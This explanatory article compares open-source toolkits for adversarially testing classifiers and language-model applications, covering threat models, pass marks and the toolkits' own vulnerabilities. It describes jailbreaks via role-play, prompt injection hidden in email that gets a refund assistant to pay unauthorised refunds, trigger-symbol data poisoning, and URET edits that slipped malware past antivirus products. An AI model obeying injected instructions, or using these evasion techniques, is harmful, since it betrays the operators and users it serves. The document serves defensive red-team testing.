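# Open-source toolkits from large technology companies for testing machine-learning models against attacks

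## What robustness toolkits are and what attacks they simulate

A robustness toolkit is software that runs attacks on a machine-learning model and measures how often they succeed. The model may be a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, or a language model, which responds to text with text. Both kinds can do well on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs designed to make them fail, which ordinary accuracy tests don't include. IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta publish open-source robustness toolkits. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Microsoft's Counterfit mostly attack classifiers. NVIDIA's garak, Meta's CyberSecEval and Microsoft's PyRIT test language models and the applications around them.

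Suppose a website uses an image classifier to screen users' uploads and block forbidden pictures. Suppose also that a shop runs a customer-support assistant, built on a language model, that reads incoming email and can issue refunds.

### One run in five steps

A run has the same five steps whether the tester attacks the upload screener or the refund assistant. The toolkit connects to the target (the model or application under test), generates attacks, determines which ones succeeded, computes a measure from those results and writes a report. For the screener, the tester wraps the classifier in a little code that lets the toolkit submit pictures and read the labels. The toolkit then alters a batch of pictures that the screener had correctly blocked and counts how many now pass. For the assistant, the toolkit may connect through a mailbox. It sends messages containing hostile instructions,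 and a scorer, the component that determines whether an attack succeeded, checks the assistant's replies or the shop's refund records.

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four scanners for language models (garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard, the last from a company of the same name). They found that all four share a design consisting of a target, a set of attacks each paired with an evaluator, and a report. ART works with labels instead of conversations, but its parts follow the same order. The tools use different names for these parts. The terms in the table come from *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), *garak* by Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) and *PyRIT* by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024).

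| Step | ART | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the target | classifier wrapper | generator | target |
| Generate attacks | attack classes | probes, which "buffs" can vary | datasets, converters, orchestrators |
| Decide which succeeded | comparison of labels | detectors | scorers |
| Compute a measure | metrics module | failure rate for each probe | success rate over stored conversations |
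| Write a report | left to the tester | log of every attempt, list of hits, web page | no fixed format; conversations can be exported |

A garak probe is a set of prompts aimed at one weakness. A PyRIT converter rewrites a prompt, for instance by translating it or turning it into an image, and an orchestrator manages the whole exchange. CyberSecEval also uses prompts as attacks and measures the results with a pass rate.

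Robustness tests vary most in what they measure. The metrics in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) mostly measure how much an input must change before the model mislabels it, or how sensitive the model's outputs are to small changes in the input. Testers of classifiers also use robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried on each. Testers of language models use attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed or of attack goals that are achieved.

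### Attacks on classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. At ART's launch, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (Nicolae and Sinn, 2018) illustrated the idea with a photograph of a giant panda. A neural network labelled the animal a capuchin after noise too faint for a person to see was added to the photograph.

A classifier $C$ gives input $x$ the label $C(x)$. In the notation of Nicolae and colleagues, an untargeted attack finds a change $\rho(x)$ such that $C(x+\rho(x)) \neq C(x)$ while keeping its size $\|\rho(x)\|_p$ small. A targeted attack fixes a label $y$ in advance and finds a change $\psi(x,y)$ such that $C(x+\psi(x,y)) = y$. The subscript $p$ sets how size is measured. With $p=\infty$ the size is the largest change to any single value in the input, with $p=2$ it is straight-line distance, and with $p=0$ it is the number of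 values that change. If the upload screener has only the labels "block" and "pass", targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) points out that some alterations fool a model that accepts 32-bit numbers but are so small that they disappear when a computer stores the same values with 8 bits. Such an alteration would never reach a screener that receives ordinary 8-bit image files, so a tester who counts it as a successful attack has measured something no uploader can do.

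Evasion attacks alter a model's inputs. For example, a user might retouch a prohibited image until an automated filter accepts it. The release post for version 1.4 of IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART) lists evasion and three other classes of attack as the threats that ART covers.

- Poisoning corrupts the training data. A user slips several hundred pictures with a small symbol in the corner into the set that the site treats as harmless, and after retraining the screener passes anything that bears the symbol.
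- Extraction copies the model. A competitor submits a hundred thousand pictures and trains its own screener on the verdicts.
- Inference reveals the training data. Somebody who holds a person's record works out that a medical model had trained on it, and so learns that the person has the disease.

An attacker's access to the model matters as much as the class of attack. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, and a black-box attack does not. The site's own engineer can calculate which change to each pixel most increases the screener's error, whereas an outside user can only upload pictures and see which ones pass. But Nicolae and colleagues describe black-box attacks that estimate the useful changes from queries alone. In other black-box attacks, the attacker builds examples against a substitute model and then uses them on the target, since examples that fool one image classifier can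 fool others. A stolen copy of the target makes an excellent substitute, and IBM's 2020 slides for LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, note that extracting a model makes stronger, white-box evasion possible. A test that assumes black-box access therefore assumes, among other things, that nobody has copied the model.

### Attacks on language models

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from attacks on generative ones. Both lists include poisoning and privacy attacks, but evasion is only on the predictive list. The generative list adds misuse, in which the attacker wants to get the model's help rather than make it err.

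A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might get a refund assistant to write abusive text by presenting the request as role-play. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a line in an email might get the assistant to pay the sender a refund they aren't owed. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, while the user in a prompt injection may be an innocent employee who asked for a summary of the inbox.

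The term "prompt injection" is used inconsistently. Derczynski and colleagues list a test for "direct" prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives in the prompt itself. Vassilev and colleagues use "indirect" for attacks where the text is hidden in other material the model reads. A vendor who claims resistance to prompt injection should state which kind was tested, because an assistant that reads strangers' email is exposed mainly to the indirect kind.

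Any of these attacks can be adaptive, meaning the attacker designs it for a particular target and its defences or adjusts it to them during the attack. If the upload screener blurs every picture before classifying it, an adaptive attacker looks for alterations that still work after the blur. An attacker targeting a chat model may read each refusal and rewrite the next message.

### From CleverHans to PyRIT

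Academic groups were already sharing attack code before the large companies took an interest. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists AdversariaLib, a Python library from the University of Cagliari, and CleverHans, the library that most influenced later toolkits. Papernot and colleagues, at Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and other institutions, named CleverHans after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

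CleverHans's developers argued that shared attack code would make results comparable. If two teams write their own attacks and one reports higher accuracy, readers cannot tell whether its model is more robust or its attack is weaker. Shared code removes that ambiguity but requires careful reporting, so the developers asked users to state the library's version, the attacks and every setting. They also promised researchers that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, likewise told readers that benchmarking with the library would make them sure of robustness to the best known attacks. These conclusions do not follow, because standard code ensures that everyone can run the same attack, but not that the attack suits the model being tested.

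IBM released ART in April 2018. Security Intelligence, IBM's security news site, presented it as an alternative to libraries that mostly offered attacks and left developers to find defences elsewhere. CleverHans did include one defence, adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. ART initially supported neural networks and images, and IBM later extended it to other kinds of model and to tabular data. IBM handed the project to the Linux Foundation in June 2020, and LF AI & Data promoted it to its "graduate" level in December 2021, citing wide adoption and contributions from several organisations.

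Microsoft followed with Counterfit in 2021. According to its launch post, Counterfit began as a set of scripts for attacking individual models and grew into a general command-line tool with terminology that penetration testers already knew. It supplied few attacks of its own and put a common interface over ART and TextAttack, a library of attacks on text models. The first release offered only evasion attacks, and Microsoft said a later update added extraction and attacks on training data. Because Counterfit borrows so much from ART, a tester who uses both may run the same attack twice, so a clean result from both is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

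The tools for testing language models were released close together. Meta published CyberSecEval in December 2023 and, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), expanded it in two more papers by August 2024. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024. It had existed for two years as a loose collection of scripts inside the company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft products before release. Microsoft credited garak as earlier work in its announcement, and garak's developers published their full account of it later that year.

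### From a wrong label to a judgement

Microsoft wrote a new tool, PyRIT, for generative systems rather than extending Counterfit to chat models. It gave three reasons in the PyRIT announcement: testers of generative systems look for harmful or false content as well as security failures, the same input can produce different outputs, and the applications vary widely in structure.

One line of code can check whether an attack on a classifier succeeded, by comparing the new label with the correct one, but no such check exists for a reply in prose. Derczynski and colleagues call detecting a language model's failures a severely challenging open problem, partly because an output that counts as a failure in one application may be harmless in another. They also discuss the argument that an attack presupposes a policy for it to violate. For example, if the refund assistant gives an angry customer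 a forty-dollar refund, that may be a successful attack or good service. A scorer can't tell which from the transcript alone, so someone must first write down what the shop permits.

The original version of CyberSecEval, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), had two parts. The first prompted models to write code and used 189 fixed rules to flag insecure practices in it. The second asked models for help with cyberattacks and used a judge model, a language model that acts as a scorer, to decide whether each reply would actually help. Bhatt and colleagues concede that helpfulness is subjective, and they counted a reply as helpful only if it was relevant to the request and contributed significantly to carrying it out.

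Across seven models, the judge flagged replies to 53% of the requests as helpful. Of the replies it flagged, 94% were helpful, but it caught only 84% of all the helpful replies. If those error rates held across the whole test, the true compliance rate would be nearer 59% (0.53 × 0.94 / 0.84). This correction isn't needed when an attack's success is measured by whether the model gives a wrong label.

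An AI assistant may refuse a message on one attempt and obey it on the next, so a single trial is weak evidence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a review by Microsoft's red team (2025) of its own experience, gives this as one reason to automate testing, because repeating an attack many times makes it possible to estimate how likely a failure is.

A model's actions are in one respect easier to score than its prose, because a ledger, for example, shows whether money moved, but they are harder to provoke realistically. Lopez Munoz and colleagues designed PyRIT's "targets" with this difficulty in mind, so a target can be a chat window, or an email or web page in which the tester plants text for a model to find.

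### Why the companies give the tools away

All four firms describe their releases as a service to everyone who builds with AI. IBM said at launch that collaborative defence was the only way to get ahead of the threat. Microsoft wrote that sharing red-teaming resources "raises all boats". Derczynski and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA, wanted to make language-model testing more accessible, including to non-specialists. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta said it hoped to "level the playing field" for developers and build trust.

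These reasons are credible as far as they go. Microsoft in particular built Counterfit and PyRIT for its own use first, and its red team had run PyRIT in more than a hundred operations by the time of the 2024 paper. But each toolkit also stands next to something its maker sells or wants others to adopt:

- IBM added ART to Cloud Pak for Data, its commercial data platform.
- Microsoft built PyRIT into its Azure AI Foundry service as the AI Red Teaming Agent, which Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced in April of that year. In November Microsoft (2025) extended the agent to systems that take actions.
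- NVIDIA's garak connects to NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for restraining language models, so that a user can compare a model's failures with and without it.
- Meta released CyberSecEval together with Llama Guard, its filter for inputs and outputs, in an announcement that also counted over 100 million downloads of its Llama models.

Microsoft reported at Counterfit's launch that 25 of 28 organisations it had surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. This evidence of need deserves some caution because the sample was small and Microsoft, which chose it, was about to release such a tool.

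Commercial interest probably affects which tests a toolkit makes easy more than it affects the quality of the attack code, which anyone can read and rerun. The 2024 paper on PyRIT lists eight supported targets, three of which are Azure services. A tester whose model runs elsewhere may have to write the connection first.

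## Choosing a toolkit and defining the attack to test

A threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change, is a better starting point for choosing a toolkit than how easily the toolkit connects to the machine-learning model. Software that imitates an uploader who retouches pictures, for example, is mostly useless for imitating a stranger who writes emails, because the two attackers have little in common.

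### Two threat models and their pass marks

A threat model also needs an attack budget, which limits the size of the change to the input or the number of queries, turns or attempts. Without a limit, the test is meaningless. For example, an uploader who can change every pixel by any amount can turn a forbidden picture into a harmless one, which the screener would be right to pass.

Here are threat models for the two invented cases, the upload screener and the refund assistant. The numbers are invented too.

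| | Upload screener | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a forbidden picture labelled "pass" | Get a refund that the shop's written policy forbids |
| Knowledge | The model's full internals, for instance from a leaked copy | The public refund policy, but not the assistant's instructions |
| Access | Uploads to the site, plus free use of the leaked copy | Sends emails and reads the replies |
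| Can change | Every colour value in the picture | The text of their own emails, but not the shop's order records |
| Budget | At most 8/255 on each colour value | Up to five emails in one conversation, which counts as one attempt |
| Success | The altered picture passes | The shop's ledger shows an unauthorised refund |
| Pass mark | Robust accuracy of at least 50% | Upper 95% confidence bound below 1% per attempt |

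An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change must satisfy $\|\rho(x)\|_\infty \leq 8/255$.

Most uploaders know far less than the attacker in the table. The tester assumes an attacker with full knowledge because copies of the screener leak, and because a screener that withstands the strongest attack within a budget also withstands the weaker ones. The second reason holds only if the test comes close to finding the strongest attack.

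Robust accuracy counts all test inputs, so the mix of test pictures affects the score. If half the pictures are harmless and the screener still passes all of them under attack, it reaches 50% robust accuracy even if it also passes every forbidden picture. For this pass mark, the tester should therefore use only forbidden pictures, and should measure separately how many harmless ones the screener blocks by mistake.

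The 50% mark is a business judgement. It means a well-informed attacker could get up to half of the forbidden pictures past the screener, which is tolerable only if moderators or user reports catch many of them.

The assistant's mark uses a one-sided confidence bound because a run can have no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of no unauthorised refunds in $n$ independent attempts would be $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. The shop therefore needs 299 attempts with no unauthorised refunds, or 473 with only one, to meet the mark.

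Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. If the shop cannot limit how often strangers write to it, it should either require a lower success rate for attacks or cap the amount that the assistant can pay out.

The tester should write both marks down before the first run. A tester who already knows that the screener scored 46% will easily find reasons why 45% was the right mark, or why 6/255 was the more realistic budget.

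### Matching the toolkit to the attacker

Besides the five familiar toolkits from IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta, there are four others to consider. IBM's URET searches for valid changes to tables, text and files. Meta's AugLy applies edits people commonly make to pictures and other media. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard attacks agents (language models that take actions) and scans the software around them. Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, tests language-model applications and can rerun its tests whenever developers change the code.

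| Toolkit | Target | Attacks | Access needed | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Classifiers and other predictive models | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | White-box or black-box | Comparison of labels |
| Counterfit | Classifiers of images, text and tables | Mostly evasion, some extraction and inference | Mostly black-box | Comparison of labels |
| URET | Classifiers of tables, text and files | Evasion | Black-box, with the model's output scores | Comparison of labels |
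| AugLy | Models that take images or other media | Everyday edits such as crops and overlays | Black-box | None; the tester compares labels |
| CyberSecEval | Language models, especially for code | Requests for code and for help with cyberattacks | Black-box | Fixed rules and a judge model |
| garak | Language models and chat applications | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage | Black-box | Detectors matched to each probe |
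| PyRIT | Generative systems, including agents | Scripted attacks over one or many turns | Black-box | Rules, classifiers or a judge model |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agents and the servers they rely on | Attacks on agents, scans for known software flaws | Black-box for agents; the scans need to reach the servers | Rules for known flaws, a judge model for replies |
| Promptfoo | Language-model applications and agents | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | Black-box | Rules or a judge model |

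ART suits the upload screener because it can run white-box attacks within a fixed pixel budget. According to LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, it works with all the popular machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. But according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for those frameworks. A site whose screener uses either framework may need an earlier version of ART, and its results may then not be comparable with those of a colleague using a newer version.

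The pixel budget also excludes many edits that an ordinary uploader can make without knowing any machine learning. Cropping a picture or pasting a caption on it changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. The documentation for Microsoft's *Counterfit* lists such edits among its image attacks, including blurring, cropping, emoji overlays and meme-style captions, which Counterfit gets from AugLy. A screener could meet its 50% mark and still let most forbidden pictures through once somebody crops them, so the site needs a second threat model for everyday edits, with its own pass mark. AugLy applies the edits that the tester picks and does not search for the crop that works best, so good results against it are weak evidence that the screener will stop an uploader who keeps trying.

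Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares tools using facts from the projects' documentation; the site has run no laboratory tests of its own. The guide advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack the real application instead of a bare model, whether it covers instructions hidden in documents and web pages, and whether it can hold a conversation over several turns. All three matter for the refund assistant because the attacker works by email and may write up to five times.

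garak meets part of this list. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that it can connect to any web interface that returns plain text or JSON, a common data format, so the shop could point it at the assistant. But its standard detectors examine the model's output, and in this threat model success means an entry in the shop's ledger. If the assistant writes "your refund is on its way" and pays nothing, the text looks like a successful attack. If it pays and does not mention it, the text looks harmless. PyRIT is a better fit because the shop's engineers can write a scorer that reads the ledger after each conversation.

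garak is still good for a cheap first scan, but the shop should not use its totals to claim a pass. It generates ten replies to each prompt by default, so thirty prompts produce 300 replies, just over the 299 that the mark requires. Those replies are not 300 independent attempts. If all thirty prompts share a weakness that the assistant happens to handle well, the other 270 replies add very little.

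Promptfoo could do the same job as PyRIT and is convenient for a team that wants to repeat the test at every release. Agent Security Index reports that Promptfoo's open-source edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, so a tester who uses it to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's should read the chosen tests closely, which the open licence allows. AI-Infra-Guard instead scans for known flaws in agent software and in MCP servers, which connect a model to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. An attacker who can only send emails might never reach those servers, but the shop also faces other attackers.

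### Inputs that must remain valid

Pixel budgets work for images because adding 3 to a colour value still gives a valid image, each pixel can change independently, and a small numerical change usually looks small. None of this holds for a mortgage application. If a table codes six kinds of underwriter as the numbers 1 to 6, changing 1 to 4 swaps one kind for an unrelated one, and 2.4 has no meaning. If one column is the sum of two others, changing it alone produces an impossible row. Program files are even more constrained, because altered malware must still run as well as evade the detector.

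*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the technical difficulty to a step called feature extraction. In malware detection, a separate program usually turns the file into features, a list of numbers that describe such things as its length and the software libraries it uses, and the classifier reads that list. Many image attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input most increase the model's error. Against a malware detector, they can follow it back only as far as the features, because counting libraries is not a smooth calculation. The attack therefore produces an altered list of numbers, and there may be no file that matches it.

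A tester using Counterfit could easily miss this problem. Microsoft's documentation lists 13 attacks for tabular data, all of which it also lists for images. One is spatial transformation, which ART's developers built to shift and rotate pictures. Eykholt and colleagues point out that Counterfit cannot enforce a tester's own rules about valid inputs, or about how one feature depends on another, because ART and TextAttack cannot. So although LF AI & Data says ART supports "all data types", including tables, its attacks can still produce impossible rows. Safety, a company that tracks Python packages, lists better handling of categories among the additions in ART 1.14.0, but for attacks that infer private attributes, not for evasion attacks.

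The Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET) modifies the input object itself. The tester lists the permitted transformations, such as replacing one character in a name, and any rules the result must obey. URET then searches a graph where each point is a possible input and each link is one permitted transformation. The attack budget is therefore the number of transformations instead of a distance.

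Take a classifier that spots domain names generated by malware, which uses such names to find its controller. URET might start from lfjx.com, try the permitted edits one at a time, and score each result $z$ by the classifier's loss,

$$\text{score}(z) = L(F(z), y),$$

where $F(z)$ is the classifier's output, $y$ is its original prediction and $L$ measures how far apart they are. A higher score means that the classifier is closer to changing its mind. URET keeps the few best names (a method called beam search), edits each of them again, and stops when the label changes or the budget runs out.

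Trying every edit takes time, so URET offers shortcuts. It can look up how much each edit helped on a sample of earlier inputs, or train a second model to predict which edit will help. Eykholt and colleagues allowed up to three edits to each of 2,000 domain names, half of them generated by malware. Trying every edit fooled the classifier on 85% of the names, the trained model on 70%, the lookup table on 45% and random choice on 23%. A tester who used the lookup table would therefore have reported about half the failure rate found by trying every edit, with the same limit of three edits. Even 85% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because beam search discards most sequences of edits at every step.

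In the same experiment, Eykholt and colleagues also tested an attack that begins with features. They used a standard image attack to compute target features for each domain name, then used URET to search for a real name with features close to the target. The success rate of the full search fell from 85% to 56%, and the average time per name rose from 0.4 to 23 seconds. They think some of the targets matched no possible domain name.

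This also affects defences such as adversarial training. When Eykholt and colleagues trained the domain-name classifier on altered features, its accuracy on URET's altered names rose only from 19% to 29%, and its accuracy on ordinary names fell from 92% to 82%. Training it on real altered names instead raised accuracy on URET's names to 45% and kept accuracy on ordinary names at 92%. The comparison favours URET somewhat, because the better defence was trained on URET's own attacks, but it shows that training against impossible inputs may not protect a model against possible ones.

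Their mortgage experiment is harder to interpret. They attacked five classifiers that approve or reject applications, changing at most two of seven fields. When it tried every change at each step, URET reversed all the decisions of three classifiers, 92% of those of a decision tree and 58% of those of a gradient boosted classifier. Changing one field was usually enough. But the seven fields included the applicant's age, gender and race. Changing the race produces a valid row, but the row describes a different person, and applicants cannot freely choose their race. The experiment may therefore have partly measured discrimination by the model, which is serious but is not evasion. The tests also included 1,000 applications that the lender should approve, which a fraudster has no reason to get rejected. A bank with a written threat model would have excluded those applications and allowed changes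 only to fields that applicants can misstate.

For malware, the team wrote six kinds of edit that should leave a program working and allowed up to three per file. URET got 38 of 93 malicious files past a detector that had recognised all of them. The team submitted those 38 to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate was 58%, against 82% for the original files, and one product caught only 6%. The sample is small, and the best product did as well as before (91% against 90%), but the result suggests that attackers can prepare files against a free detector and use them against commercial ones they have never examined.

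URET guarantees only that altered inputs meet the tester's own definition of validity. If a permitted edit breaks one program in ten, URET will still count the broken programs as successful attacks. Before reporting a success rate, the tester should run a sample of the altered programs or, for tabular data, have someone who knows the data inspect a sample of the altered rows.

### Which toolkits are still maintained

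An abandoned toolkit can still run, but its attacks become outdated and nobody fixes it. The table lists the licence, latest release and last recorded code change for six of the projects.

| Toolkit | Licence | Latest release | Last recorded code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | MIT | 1.20.1, 7 July 2025 | 12 December 2025, as of June 2026 |
| Counterfit | MIT | 1.1.0 | 4 October 2023, as of March 2025 |
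| garak | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| PyRIT | MIT | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9, 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Promptfoo | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |

The figures for the last four come from Agent Security Index, which collected them from GitHub on 9 November 2026. Both licences allow commercial use and modification, so licensing is rarely the deciding factor. Anyone considering URET, AugLy or CyberSecEval can find the same details in the project's own repository.

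Counterfit looks abandoned, although Microsoft does not say so in its documentation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to the code between October 2023 and March 2025. It also listed 24 open issues and showed that Microsoft had not archived the project, which is the usual way to announce that work has stopped. The installation instructions still set up Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2024, and still describe macOS support as work in progress. A tester starting today has little reason to choose Counterfit over ART, which supplies many of Counterfit's attacks and has had later releases.

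Development of ART, IBM Research's toolbox, has slowed but not stopped. The latest version is more than a year old, but the repository for Nicolae and colleagues' paper was updated five months after that release. ART's age matters less for the upload screener than it would for a chat model, because the standard attacks within a pixel budget are mathematical procedures that go out of date more slowly than jailbreaks.

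PyRIT, which Lopez Munoz and colleagues described in 2024, has changed the most. Version 1.0.0, released in July 2026, changed the internal structure of its attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers, so scripts written for older versions may need rewriting. It also added techniques from garak, so a model that passes the tests in both tools may have partly passed the same tests twice, as with Counterfit and ART.

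### Security flaws in the toolkits

Testers run toolkits on machines that hold unreleased models, private data and passwords for other systems, and they often load files from strangers into the toolkits. A flaw in a toolkit can therefore do more damage than the weakness the toolkit was meant to find.

*CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes such a flaw in ART 1.20.1 and earlier. The flaw is in the component for Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs as automated pipelines. The component loads model files using Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as data. It does not turn on the PyTorch setting that accepts only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who can place a crafted file where the pipeline looks for models can therefore run any code on the machine.

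If the website uses this pipeline to test a new upload screener it is considering from an outside supplier, a malicious file could take over the test machine before ART alters any pictures.

Two more flaws in the same component let an attacker run code by putting it where the software expects a setting. One affects the settings for the range of pixel values and the input's shape, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail*, and the other affects those for the loss function and optimiser, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-31228*. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* rates the severity of all three flaws at 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* rates the pixel-range flaw at 8.8 and assumes that the attacker already has some access to the system. Red Hat's assumption is more realistic for a company where only a few trusted engineers can edit the pipeline.

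Updating ART does not fix the model-loading flaw that NVD published in May 2026. The latest release, version 1.20.1, came out ten months earlier. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed no fixed version in July, and Arawa's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) lists neither a fix nor a workaround from the developers. Red Hat advises companies to let only trusted users create or change the pipelines. That stops someone from tampering with the settings, but it does not protect a trusted engineer who unknowingly loads a supplier's poisoned file.

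Testers who call ART from their own scripts avoid these three flaws because they don't use the Kubeflow component, but any script that carelessly loads an untrusted pickle file has the same weakness. It is safest to run the tests on a disposable machine that has no passwords for live systems and no connection to the company's network.

AI-Infra-Guard's web platform has no authentication. Agent Security Index repeats the project's warning about this and advises against exposing the platform to the public internet. Anyone who can open the page can presumably start scans, including scans of internal systems that an outsider could not otherwise reach. A company that uses the platform should keep it on a private network and put its own login in front of it.

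Whichever toolkit the shop picks, it should test a copy of the refund assistant, because a successful attack on the live one pays out real money. The copy should have the same instructions and tools but write to a dummy ledger.

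## Testing a classifier against altered inputs

The site chooses ART to test its upload screener and collects 1,000 forbidden pictures that the screener should block. (The pictures and all the screener's results are invented.) The tester wraps the model, measures its accuracy on the unaltered pictures, runs attacks from those that need little computation to the strongest, and reports robust accuracy at several budgets. A mistake in the wrapping can make every later attack too weak, but ART will usually still produce a result.

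### Wrapping the model

ART's attacks work with many machine-learning frameworks because they call a wrapper instead of the model itself. In the design Nicolae and colleagues describe, every wrapper returns predictions, and wrappers for some models also return gradients. Which attacks a tester can run depends on whether gradients are available. A random forest, for example, has no useful gradients, so the tester needs an attack that uses only predictions or one designed for decision trees.

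The tester gives the wrapper the range of valid input values and any preprocessing that the model expects. HEART is a library that extends ART. Its tutorial *How to Simulate AutoAttack* wraps a network that takes 224-by-224-pixel pictures with colour values from 0 to 1. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture has 150,528 values. This section assumes that the screener takes pictures in the same form.

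The range of pixel values matters because several of ART's best-known attacks have a default budget of 0.3, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 76.5/255, almost ten times the site's budget of 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of one step, and rounding the picture to whole numbers removes the change. The same default can therefore make a screener seem much weaker or much stronger than it is.

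Preprocessing causes a similar error. For many image models, the tester has to subtract an average from each colour value and divide the result by a constant. ART can do this inside the wrapper, which keeps the budget in the picture's own units. If the tester instead divides by 0.25 before passing the pictures to ART, the scale stretches by a factor of four, and an intended budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 2/255 in the picture.

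If the site blurs or compresses every upload before classifying it, the wrapper should include that step. ART applies the step before each prediction and calculates gradients through it, or approximates them if the step has no gradient.

The tester then measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures that the model classifies correctly. The wrapped screener blocks 940 of the 1,000, or 94%. This should match the result from the site's ordinary tests on the same pictures. If those tests gave 94% but the wrapped model gave only 70%, the preprocessing would probably be wrong, and running attacks would be pointless until the tester fixed it.

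### One step along the gradient

ART's documentation lists 56 evasion attacks, although some are the same attack written for different frameworks. Many fall outside the site's threat model, such as those that target speech recognition or use printed stickers. Of the relevant attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the least compute.

FGSM takes the gradient of the model's loss $L(x,y)$, which is higher when the model's scores for input $x$ fit the label $y$ less well. It then moves every colour value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

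$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}\big(x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, C(x))),\; x_{\min},\; x_{\max}\big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the model's current label, and "clip" sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces $C(x)$ with the desired label and the plus sign with a minus. The attack requires only one gradient calculation.

A model with three features is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and its bias $-0.9$, and let it block any input with a score above zero. The input $(0.6, 0.3, 0.4)$ scores

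$$2(0.6) - 0.3 + 0.5(0.4) - 0.9 = 0.2,$$

so the model blocks it. An attacker who may change each feature by at most $e$ should lower the first, raise the second and lower the third. These changes reduce the score by $2e$, $e$ and $0.5e$, or $3.5e$ in total. The label can flip once $3.5e$ exceeds 0.2, which means once $e$ exceeds about 0.057.

With $e = 0.05$, the attacker's best input is $(0.55, 0.35, 0.35)$, which scores 0.025, and the model still blocks it. With $e = 0.06$, the best input is $(0.54, 0.36, 0.34)$, which scores $-0.01$ and passes. FGSM finds these inputs in one step because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

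Random noise is a much weaker test. Of the eight ways to shift all three features up or down by 0.06, only one flips the label. The difference between an attacker's best shifts and random ones grows with the number of features. If a linear model gave equal weight to each of a picture's 150,528 colour values, the best shifts would change its score about 388 times as much as random shifts typically do (388 is the square root of 150,528), because random shifts mostly cancel out. A vendor who reports only that a model tolerates random noise has therefore given very little evidence that it resists attacks.

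FGSM also works on neural networks, which are not linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the paper that introduced it, reported that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted.

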